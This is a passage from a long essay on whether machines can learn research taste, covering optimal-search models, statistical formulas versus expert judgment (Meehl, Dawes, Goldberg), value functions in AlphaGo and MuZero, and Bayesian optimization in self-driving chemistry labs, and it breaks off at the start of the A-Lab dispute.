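Copies of an AI system that share all their experience resemble Zollman's fully connected group if each copy picks whatever looks best, though Sourbut counts this sharing as an advantage. If many laboratories consult the same judge, they may all pursue the idea it ranks highest. Even a judge with perfect forecasts would have to consider how many people were already working on each idea, and recommend different ideas to different laboratories.

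### What the models leave out

All these models start with a list of options. A researcher who reframes her problem adds an option that was not on the list, and Weitzman notes that his model omits new opportunities. In later models, the searcher can pay to look for more options. She then has to estimate how likely she is to find a good one. This may be possible in a field where new ideas appear at a steady rate, but it is much harder when the next idea may be unlike any before it.

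The basic models also treat options as independent, so Pandora learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one. In research, a single experiment often changes the prospects of many projects. If a drug fails because its target plays no part in the disease, every other drug aimed at that target looks worse. Weitzman thought it plausible that such an experiment should come earlier, other things being equal, but he saw no simple rule for how much earlier. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that index rules remain optimal for many ways of learning during the search. That result doesn't cover cases where one project changes another's actual value, as when a new microscope makes many other experiments possible.

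In the usual bandit problem, the gambler sees each payoff before choosing again, but research results can take years to arrive. Weitzman accounts for delay only by discounting the reward. If project B's result took ten years to arrive and the researcher discounted the future at 5% a year, its index would fall from 40 to about 4.6, and she should start with A. This calculation assumes she knows that B has a one in ten chance of success. A machine that has to learn such odds from experience would need the results of many similar projects, each of which would also take ten years.

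## Statistical formulas against expert judgment

The argument's second premise is that machines have learned this kind of judgment before. The oldest evidence for it comes from the forecasts of parole boards and psychologists, who have had records of many similar cases since the 1920s.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas. The experts, usually clinical psychologists, studied a person's file and judged, for example, how well they would do at college or whether they would commit another crime. The formulas combined a few facts from the file. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the experts had.

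The largest test of Meehl's conclusion is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis that pooled 136 earlier comparisons of experts with formulas or other fixed procedures. All concerned human health or behaviour, and most came from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies (46%), the two did about equally well in 65 (48%), and the experts did better in 8 (6%). On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, which is a modest advantage. But a formula costs almost nothing to use, so it is often preferable even when it is only as accurate as the experts.

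### Why crude formulas do well

Graduate admissions resemble research taste because a department has to predict who will become a good researcher. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes 111 students whom the University of Oregon's psychology department admitted between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the faculty rated each student, from 1 for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty to 5 for the outstanding ones. Dawes measured how well earlier information predicted these ratings by using correlation, which is 0 when a forecast is unrelated to the outcome and 1 when the two line up perfectly.

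The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings. Dawes also tried a formula that combined a student's entrance exam score, college grades and the selectivity of their college. When he fitted the weight of each measure to half the students and tested the formula on the other half, the correlation was 0.38. When he instead put the three measures on a common scale and added them with equal weight, the correlation was 0.48.

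The committee's figure is weak evidence by itself. It covers only 23 of the students, because the committee had changed its rating scale, and with so few the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The comparison also suffers from selective labels. The faculty could rate only students the committee had admitted, so the comparison doesn't count the committee's correct rejections of applicants who would have struggled. This affects the formulas too, but probably less, since the committee's judgment decided who got in. The outcome measured is also the faculty's opinion of a student, which may differ from the quality of the student's research.

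Equal weights work partly because different weights can produce similar scores. Suppose two measures, X and Y, are unrelated and on the same scale. One person scores applicants by 2X + Y and another by X + 2Y. Their scores have a correlation of 0.80, even though they disagree about which measure matters more. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimates that a formula needs 15 to 20 cases for each measure before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal ones.

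Experts still have to choose the measures and know whether a higher value on each is better or worse. Dawes thinks they do this well but are much worse at combining the measures. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did.

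### Copying a judge without the inconsistency

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested a way to improve on expert judgment without fitting a formula to known outcomes. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted that psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Yet 25 of the 29 formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist's own ratings did. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72% of them still did better than their psychologist.

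Psychologists call this bootstrapping, and the usual explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently. Suppose a reviewer scores research proposals by adding up marks for importance and feasibility. By her rule, proposal A deserves 8 points and proposal B deserves 7. But her mood as she reads each proposal adds or subtracts a point with equal probability, so A gets 9 or 7 and B gets 8 or 6. She ranks A first in three of the four equally likely combinations, but ranks B first when A gets 7 and B gets 8. A formula fitted to hundreds of her past scores averages out the moods and recovers her rule, so it always ranks A first.

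Now suppose that in pairs like this one, the proposal that her rule favours turns out better 70% of the time. The formula is then right 70% of the time, but she is right less often:

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

Goldberg's data show the same effect. The formulas had an average correlation of 0.31 with the true diagnoses. The psychologists' own correlation was roughly

0.31 × 0.77 + 0.05 = 0.29

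where 0.77 measures how closely they followed their own formulas and 0.05 is what they gained by noticing patterns that a simple sum leaves out. (The average Goldberg reports is 0.28.) They did see something the formulas missed, but they lost about 0.07 through inconsistency, which was more than they gained.

A formula that copies a judge also copies any mistake the judge makes every time, so the reviewer's formula can never do better than the 70% her rule allows. Averaging many judges also removes noise, and in Goldberg's data averaging worked better than copying a single judge. The average of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33.

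Dawes compared such copies with cruder formulas, including some that gave each measure a random weight with the correct sign. The table gives the correlations for three of his tasks.

| What was to be predicted | Average judge | Copy of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (861 patients, 11 scores) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
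| First-year grades (90 students, 10 measures) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings (111 students, 3 measures) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The random formulas did about as well as the copies, or better. So a copy can outperform the judge even if the only expertise it contains is something as basic as high grades being a good sign. If a language model trained to imitate experts' ratings of research ideas predicts better than the experts, it may have learned their taste, or it may only be applying a few obvious preferences more consistently than they do.

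The last column bears directly on learning from feedback. With 861 patients, fitting the weights to outcomes clearly helped. In both student samples, which were much smaller, it did worse than adding up the measures. The formulas that did best in the student samples weren't fitted to outcomes, so they show that experts are easier to beat than one might think, but they are poor precedents for training taste on results.

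Dawes knew of one published study in which bootstrapping, or fitting a formula to experts' judgments, did not beat the experts. In that study, by Libby, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time and the formulas 72%. Goldberg rescaled some of the financial ratios and found that most of the formulas then did better than the officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the companies correctly.

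### Broken legs

Meehl recognised that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone who knows about this one can ignore the formula's prediction.

Research also has broken-leg cases. A proposal may look excellent until somebody notices that the test questions are in the training data, or that a rival published the same result last week. But experts who are allowed to make exceptions tend to make too many. Suppose a formula is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two of its 30 errors are broken-leg cases. An expert spots both, but also overrules the formula in 18 other cases for reasons that have no bearing on whether it is right. She corrects the two broken-leg cases and about five other errors, but makes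 about 13 correct answers wrong, so the total falls from 70 to about 64. She would have to be right in more than half of her exceptions to improve on the formula.

When places are limited, exceptions also displace other candidates, who are easy to overlook. Dawes points out that a department that admits a low-scoring applicant for a special talent must reject someone with a higher score, who might have shown an equal talent if the department had looked for it. Likewise, a laboratory that makes room for a favourite idea drops another that it has examined less closely.

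### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman documented errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions worked well. They wrote their joint paper to find out where they disagreed, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that valid cues exist, and the expert must have had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn them.

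Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing an infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. In a study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because history is too complex to forecast that far ahead. They add that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their task meets the conditions.

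These conditions support Nanda's view that researchers learn to design experiments long before they learn to choose projects. A machine can partly make up for a lack of practice by learning from many researchers' results, but it can't make up for an irregular environment. If nothing in an idea's description is related to its outcome, more records will not help.

The experts Wen and colleagues tested on AI research ideas did about as well as chance. This might be because success is unpredictable or only because people get too little feedback to learn to predict it, and the experts' failure alone doesn't show which. If a model reliably does better on new ideas, some regularity must exist. According to Kahneman and Klein, formulas have one of their clearest advantages over people when regularities are weak, because statistics can detect cues that people overlook and a formula applies them every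 time. But weak cues also limit how accurate any forecast can be.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. A laboratory head who gives her favourite ideas the best people and the most computing time can likewise make her own forecasts come true. A model trained on her records would learn that ideas of that kind succeed, even though the extra help caused their success.

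### From application forms to research ideas

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives a modern theoretical account of Meehl's result. The problems Meehl studied had a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and he judged the forecasts only by how well they did on average.

Wen and colleagues' pairs of research ideas fit this description, because each question has two possible answers and the score is an average. An average is useful to a company that makes thousands of small choices about training language models, but less useful to a scientist who will choose a ten-year programme only once.

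The measures a formula needs are harder to find for research ideas. Kahneman and Klein list what an organisation needs before it relies on a formula, including an adequate set of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases and little risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Every applicant to Oregon had grades and an exam score, and higher was better for both. A new way to filter training data and a plan to study errors in benchmarks have no such measures in common. Even when a measure applies to both, it may be unclear whether a higher score is better. More novelty improves a dull idea but can make a strange one less likely to work, and simply adding up scores fails if a higher score is sometimes worse.

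In the older studies, people turned each case into numbers and a formula combined them. A language model could do the first step by reading each proposal and answering the same questions about it, such as whether anyone has tried the idea before and whether the experiment could separate the competing explanations. A formula could then add up the answers. This would need few outcome labels, but it would depend on experts having chosen the right questions. Researchers could instead train the model directly on outcomes, as Wen and colleagues did, and let it find the relevant features itself. That needs more data, and it makes it harder to tell whether the model has found signs of a good idea or only signs of a well-funded laboratory.

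A model that reads the whole proposal may also take account of an unusual but decisive fact, such as a broken leg, which a fixed formula cannot do. But its answers depend partly on the order in which the ideas are presented, which brings back the inconsistency that formulas remove. Asking several times, in both orders, and averaging the answers should help for the same reason that averaging the judgments of Goldberg's psychologists did. It would help less if the answers shared the same mistake, which is possible because they all come from one model.

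Beating human experts is also a weak test if they do no better than chance. The older studies suggest adding a comparison with a crude formula based on two or three facts about each idea, such as the authors' previous success and the computing budget. In Libby's study, a formula that was right 76% of the time would have looked like an advance if compared only with the loan officers, although dividing assets by liabilities did better.

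## Value functions in game-playing programs

A strong Go player can see at a glance that a position is good without being able to list the reasons. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, nobody found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from records of games and later from playing against themselves. If research taste is a similar skill, a machine might learn it even though researchers can't write it down.

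Such programs learn a value function, which estimates how well things will turn out from a given position, such as the chance of winning. In principle, a computer could find the true value of every position by working through all possible continuations, but Go has far too many. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give figures of about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game. With a good value function, a program can look only a few moves ahead and judge the positions it reaches. A researcher with ten ideas would similarly like to judge where each one leads without finishing all ten projects.

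### The temporal-difference update

A game has many moves but only one result, so a program has to work out which moves deserve the credit. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed in the 1980s, does this by comparing each estimate with the one that follows it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current position, s′ is the next position, and r is any reward received on the way. The discount γ sets how much later rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far each new observation moves the estimate. The term in brackets measures how far the new estimate of the position's value is above or below the old one.

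Suppose a research project has two stages, an idea and a pilot experiment. A program values the idea at 0.30 and the pilot at 0.40, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure 0. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 1. The pilot succeeds and the project ends, so no later position adds any value:

pilot: 0.40 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.46

The idea earned no reward itself, but it led to a pilot that the program now values at 0.46:

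idea: 0.30 + 0.1 × (0.46 − 0.30) = 0.316

One success changes the estimates only slightly, but over many projects, those for early choices come to reflect the results the choices led to.

The program can also learn before a project ends. If it had updated its estimate of the idea's value as soon as the pilot began, when it still valued the pilot at 0.40, it would have raised that estimate to 0.31. This could ease the shortage of feedback that Nanda and Olah describe, which is worst for the earliest choices. But these early updates depend on the accuracy of later estimates. If the program overrates a certain kind of pilot, it will also overrate ideas that lead to such pilots, until enough final results correct both.

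### Checkers and backgammon

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that used an early form of this method. The program adjusted its estimate of a position to match the estimate it got by looking several moves ahead.

The best-known early success came in backgammon, where the dice allow several hundred continuations per turn, too many for deep search to be practical. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that started with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. At first its games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. After 200,000 games, a version given only the checker positions played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. Adding the features that experts had helped design for Neurogammon made the new program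 much stronger than Neurogammon. A later version lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

TD-Gammon also changed how experts play. For 30 years they had played certain opening rolls with a bold move called slotting, and a program trained to imitate them would have learned to do the same. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, which top players tried and then adopted almost universally.

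Tesauro's network first learned simple rules, such as avoiding exposed checkers, and these alone made it better than a typical human beginner. Dawes's crude formulas also did well despite their simplicity. Tesauro expected simple rules to help less in chess and Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it.

He also found that the network's estimates were often wrong by more than the difference between a good move and a bad one, but it still chose good moves. The moves available in one turn lead to similar positions, so the network makes similar mistakes about all of them. Suppose two moves are really worth 0.50 and 0.45, and the network overrates both by 0.12. It rates them 0.62 and 0.57, still in the right order. If it overrated only the second, the order would be wrong. A model may therefore be good at comparing two versions of an experiment but poor at comparing ideas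 from different fields, because its mistakes about those ideas are less likely to cancel out.

### AlphaGo and the shared result

AlphaGo, built at Google DeepMind, learned in three stages. In the first, Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a policy to imitate experts, using 30 million positions from games between them on an online Go server. The policy predicted the expert's next move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from other groups. In the second stage, the policy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning. The improved policy won more than 80% of its games against the first-stage policy.

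In the third stage, the team trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. They first used complete human games and labelled every position with the game's result. The network's mean squared error (the average squared difference between its prediction and the result) was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on, but 0.37 on new ones. It had overfitted, memorising results instead of learning what makes a position good. Successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. At about 150 moves per game, 30 million positions come from only about 200,000 games, each with one result.

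To fix this, the team had the improved policy play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no longer relying much on memory. Research records have the same weakness as the human games. If a successful paper reports 20 experiments and a model trains on each as a separate success, the model can learn to recognise the paper. Laboratories can't fix this the same way, because none can run 30 million projects and keep one decision from each.

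During a game, AlphaGo combined a policy network and a value network in a search. The policy network suggested moves, and the value network judged the resulting positions, with help from quick simulated games. The search also gave a bonus to moves it had seldom tried, much like the upper-confidence rule for bandit problems. The policy trained to imitate human moves worked better in the search than the stronger policy trained by reinforcement learning, which had beaten it in direct play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. If research is similar, a good judge of ideas may be best paired with a proposer that generates varied ideas, even if the proposer's top choice is often wrong.

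AlphaGo defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, four games to one (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

### Learning without human games or known rules

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it only the rules and started it from random play. One network both suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. In each position the program searched ahead and usually found a better move than the network had first suggested. The team then trained the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict who won. The improved network made the next searches better, and the cycle repeated. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo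 Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

The team also trained an identical network on human games. This network predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program could beat it within a day of training. Predicting what experts will choose is therefore a different skill from choosing well.

AlphaGo Zero relied on search as well as intuition. A larger version of the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it played the move its network ranked highest without searching. The lower rating was slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui. (A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about 75% of games.) The network also learned from the better moves that the search found, and the search could find them only because the program could compute exactly which position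 each move would lead to.

Better judgment reduces the amount of search a program needs. AlphaZero, which applied the same approach to chess, shogi and Go, beat the leading chess program Stockfish. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million.

MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), learned to plan without being given the rules. It learned a model that predicts the reward, the value of the resulting position and the move to play next for an imagined sequence of moves. The model doesn't have to reproduce the board, as long as those predictions are accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record across 57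 Atari video games.

### How research differs from a game

Silver and Sutton want to extend this approach to science. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, and that rewards based on experts' advance judgments stop an agent from finding better ideas that the experts underrate. But they acknowledge that the earlier game-playing agents did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. Five differences help explain why.

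A Go program knows the rules, so it knows what position each move will produce, whereas a researcher runs an experiment because she doesn't know what the result will be. MuZero partly removes this difference, since it learned from experience to predict the consequences of its moves. However, its model predicts a single outcome for each move. Research involves both chance and hidden information, but Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events to later work, and their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

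A Go program also has a perfect, fast simulator. AlphaGo Zero needed no physical board and only about 0.4 seconds of computation per move. Tesauro noted in 1995 that this advantage might disappear outside games, for example in a financial market, where a program may have only a fixed amount of historical data. MuZero can plan with a learned model instead of a simulator. In Go, this model worked as well as a perfect one even in searches about 100 times longer than those it had trained on. In Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulated sequences, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

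Some researchers are trying to build a similar model of research. *JANUS* (2026) uses a learned world model to score each proposed experiment on three criteria: how much it should improve the best result so far, how much it would clarify what to do next, and whether it would open new opportunities. The second criterion is close to the value of information, and the third is meant to account for options not yet on the list. But such a model needs experience to learn from. MuZero still trained on the real games, and its largest Atari runs used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

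Nobody disputes who won a game of Go, but researchers can disagree for decades about whether a finding was important. MuZero doesn't address this problem, because it learns to predict a reward that the game supplies. Silver and Sutton argue that the world offers many measurable signals that could serve as rewards. An agent could use tensile strength in a simulator when looking for a stronger material, or carbon dioxide measurements when trying to reduce global warming. A neural network could combine such signals to suit a user's goal and adjust the combination in response to their feedback. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a personal blog post, objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should become rewards or which should prevail when two conflict. This objection is weak for the search for a stronger material, but much stronger for political science, where Hall and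 Myers's graders could not agree on which questions were better.

Another way to get a clear score is to choose problems that have one, as Jaffe and Sherburn did for TasteVal. But they say a large gap remains between their tasks and frontier AI research.

The game also stays fixed. A good Go position is still good after a program has won from it a million times, but repeating a published discovery is worth much less than making it the first time. A discovery may also change which questions other researchers should ask. MuZero doesn't remove this difference either, since it learned each game separately and the rules never changed during training. Silver and Sutton propose agents that keep learning for as long as they run. That would help if informative results arrived faster than the field changed, which is more likely in software than in drug development.

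Finally, a game-playing program can return to the same position repeatedly and try every move, but a laboratory that funded one of two proposals in 2019 can't go back and fund the other instead. One response is to learn more from each record. MuZero Reanalyze uses its latest network to find better moves to learn from in old games. With 200 million frames per Atari game, 1% of what the largest runs used, its median score was 731% on a scale where 100% is human level. The best earlier method scored 431% with the same amount of data, and MuZero scored 2,041% in the largest runs. Reanalyzing old records can therefore replace some new experience, but 200 million frames is still more than a month of continuous play.

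In research, the closest equivalent of unlimited replay is to carry out every candidate idea, including those a researcher would normally reject. *rTaste* (2026), a benchmark of early research judgment, cites work by Vasu and colleagues that does this to train a model that scores hypotheses. This is feasible only when each trial is quick and inexpensive. Silver and Sutton note that drug trials cannot be completed overnight.

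### A value function for research projects

*Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) applies the analogy directly. In this system, built at Meta, a summary of the project so far corresponds to a board position, and a whole investigation corresponds to a move. A language model reads the summary and either writes instructions for the next investigation or ends the project. A separate agent carries out the instructions and records what it found. Training changes only the model that makes the choices, so the credit or blame for an investigation goes to the single decision that started it, however long the investigation takes.

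The same model also learns a value function, which forecasts how much the project's best score will still improve. Suppose the best score is 0.5. The first investigation fails, the second raises the score to 0.6 and the third raises it to 0.8. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the remaining improvement at the start is 0.3. If the model had forecast only 0.2 at the start, but forecasts 0.3 after the failure because it has ruled out a false lead, the bracket in the temporal-difference formula is

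0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1

and the failed investigation earns credit. Wen and colleagues' outcome labels can't give such credit, but a value function can, provided that its forecasts are good enough to recognise progress before the score improves.

Samanta and colleagues trained the system on approximate scores that were easy to compute, then tested it with separate final evaluations that it never saw while working. Training improved its final results in all four of their environments: finding formulas that fit data, discovering physical laws, working out networks of causes, and designing small neural networks. The model's value forecasts also improved when it first trained on other environments, which suggests that some signs of progress are common to different kinds of research.

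These experiments keep several advantages of games, since they all run on computers, somebody else has set the problem, and a program can score the work. The value function forecasts what this system will achieve if it continues, so it gives a promising project a low value if the system is bad at that kind of work. AlphaGo's value network likewise predicted the results of games that AlphaGo's own policy played.

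The value function also doesn't rate the possible next investigations. In Go, a program can choose a move by using the rules to work out the position each move leads to, then comparing the values of those positions. A researcher with ten ideas doesn't know what state her project will be in after she tests any of them, so to choose between them she would also need a model of what each test is likely to find.

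## Learned choice of experiments in drug and materials laboratories

Some chemistry laboratories already use models to predict the likely result of each experiment. In a self-driving laboratory, a program picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the program learns from the result, whether the experiment succeeded or failed, before picking the next one.

### The loop and expected improvement

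According to *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a paper on AI agents for such laboratories, the usual planning method for many tasks in chemistry is Bayesian optimization, which suits expensive experiments with few earlier results. Before it starts, chemists choose a property to improve, such as the yield of a reaction. They also list the candidates, such as every combination of ten solvents and five temperatures. The program then repeats four steps:

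1. A model predicts each candidate's result and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
2. A rule called the acquisition function uses both numbers to pick the next candidate, or a batch of them.
3. A robot or a chemist runs the test.
4. The program refits the model to all the results so far.

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar candidates give similar results. If a reaction yields 40% at 60 °C and 50% at 80 °C, the model might predict about 45% at 70 °C with little uncertainty, but its prediction for 120 °C would be much more uncertain. A failed experiment is also useful, because it lowers the predictions for similar candidates.

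One common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate will beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero:

EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f*) ÷ σ

Here μ is the predicted result, σ is its uncertainty (as a standard deviation), and f* is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the chance that the candidate beats f* if the possible results follow a bell curve, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

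Suppose the best result so far is 10. The model predicts 10.5 for candidate A, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and 9 for candidate B, with an uncertainty of 3.

A: z = 5, so EI = 0.5 × 1.000 + 0.1 × 0.000 = 0.50

B: z = −0.33, so EI = −1 × 0.369 + 3 × 0.377 = 0.76

The program tests B first, although B has the lower forecast. B has only a 37% chance of scoring above 10, but when it does, it exceeds 10 by about 2 points on average. A is almost certain to score above 10, but by only about half a point. If B scores 12, A is no longer worth testing, but if B scores 7, the program can still test A next.

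Expected improvement is the value of information for someone who will run one more test and then use the best candidate found. It leaves out what a test might reveal about other candidates, though that information still improves the model when it is refitted.

*Bayesian optimization- and high-throughput-guided synthesis of monofluoroalkenes via defluorinative C–C bond formation* applied this rule to a list of 376 reaction conditions. The chemists measured all 376, but the program received only the results for the 53 it selected. It repeatedly picked conditions with uncertain results that were not obvious follow-ups to the best one so far, and some of these tests helped rule out misleading directions. The best condition it found gave a yield of 65%. A random selection of 53 conditions would have had a 14% chance of including that one.

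### Halicin

The best-known success in drug research came from a model that ranked candidates without a feedback loop. In 2020 Stokes and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which molecules stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They trained it on laboratory results for 2,335 molecules, according to the medical review *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*. Most of these molecules had failed to stop the bacteria, so the network had many failures to learn from.

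They then applied the network to molecules it had not seen, including a library of 6,111 compounds described in *Machine Learning in Antibacterial Drug Design*. They chose which of the highest-scoring molecules to test, considering chemical structure and availability. One was an enzyme inhibitor that they renamed halicin. It killed bacteria by a different mechanism from conventional antibiotics and worked in mice infected with a strain resistant to all the usual drugs. They also searched more than 107 million other molecules and found eight more antibacterial compounds.

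Halicin is evidence that a model can learn from laboratory results to find a good candidate unlike the known ones. But a single discovery is weak evidence of how well the model chooses compared with a chemist searching the same library. The network also made its predictions from a fixed set of results. *Improving Generalizability in Whole-Cell Antibiotic Discovery Through Active Learning* later added a loop in which the model picks the molecules whose test results would improve it most. The paper reports substantially more hits and a real search for drugs against the bacterium that causes Lyme disease.

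### Comparisons with chance

To find out whether learned choice helps, researchers need to compare it with a series of experiments chosen another way. The simplest alternative is random choice, which works surprisingly well. About 69 random tests give a 50% chance of finding a candidate in the top 1%.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that made such comparisons. In the median study, the learned method needed a sixth as many experiments as the reference method to reach the same result, which would reduce those 69 tests to about 12. The reduction ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold and tended to be larger when there were more factors to adjust. The gap between the best learned result and the best random result peaked at around 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable factor, then shrank as random testing caught up.

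The median probably overstates the method's benefit. A laboratory physically ran both series of experiments in only 7 of the 33 comparisons that Adesiji and colleagues tabulate. Most of the others replayed old experiments from a table, so the program could choose only tests that somebody had already thought worth running. Only about 40% of the self-driving laboratory studies that Adesiji and colleagues found reported any benchmark, and a team whose program did no better than chance has less reason to publish one.

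Choosing experiments with a learned model may also work no better than choosing them at random, or even work worse. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), an ecology review, lists three conditions in which this can happen: when the model starts with almost no data, when it has to pick a large batch at once, and when the cases it will face differ from those it trained on. All three are common in research. A laboratory entering a new field, for example, has few results of its own, and it may commit a year's budget to experiments before seeing how any of them turn out.

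### Comparisons with chemists

Beating random choice is a low standard for research taste. *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether active learning does better than an informed person choosing the experiments. The few direct comparisons suggest that the answer depends on how many experiments each may run.

Shields and colleagues built an online game for *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (2021). Fifty expert chemists chose conditions for a reaction, and the game showed them the yields from real experiments. A Bayesian optimization program played 50 times on the same data. Adesiji and colleagues report that the chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the program's average was higher by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments, the program found the best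 conditions, which none of the chemists found.

The chemists started ahead because they already knew some chemistry, while the program needed results before it could predict anything. For someone who has time for only five tests, as is common when each takes months, the chemists' knowledge was more useful than the program's ability to learn. The same applies to the researcher with ten ideas and time to test two.

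Sin, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence*, ran a laboratory comparison at the drug company Roche. They wanted to join two molecules using a nickel catalyst, which is cheaper than the usual palladium but harder to work with. Chemists designed two plates of 48 different reactions each and saw the first plate's results before designing the second. Their best yield was about 5%, low enough that a company might have given up on the reaction.

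The team then started again without those results, using a program to search a list of 88,000 conditions. After five batches of 96 reactions, the best yield was 76%. The program had no results to learn from when it picked the first batch, so it used a formula that spreads the tests evenly over the list. The best yield in that batch was 51%. The evenly spread first batch therefore accounted for 46 of the 71 percentage points by which the program beat the chemists, and the later batches for only 25.

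The form of nickel affected the reaction far more than the choice of ligand, a molecule that attaches to the metal, and the reaction worked equally well with no added ligand. The chemists had expected the choice of ligand to matter most, so in this case their experience had led them to focus on the wrong variable. A method with no expectations about chemistry avoided this mistake.

The chemists also contributed to the last improvement. The best yield had stopped rising by the fourth batch, and for the fifth, the program proposed several reactions in a solvent it had hardly tried. The chemists knew this batch would be the last, so exploring had little further use. They switched the program to picking the reactions with the highest forecast yields, and that batch produced the 76% yield. They also ran the program's original proposals, which did worse.

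Sin and colleagues also report improving the process for making one drug ingredient in 4 weeks, compared with 6 months for the original development. This comparison is less informative because the later team already knew which impurity had caused trouble and used that experience to draw up its list of conditions.

Using past results to choose the next experiment may be worthwhile even in biology, where a test can take weeks. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* describes a robot that Kanda and colleagues built to turn stem cells into retinal cells. The robot tested 143 of about 200 million possible conditions in 111 days, and its best result scored 88% higher than the best earlier manual cultures. The robot both chose the conditions and handled the cells, so some of the gain may come from steadier handling.

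### The A-Lab dispute

All these programs treat their measurements as correct. The dispute over A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, concerned what happens when the measurements are doubtful. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in *Nature* in November 2023, claimed that A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, according to Chemistry World.

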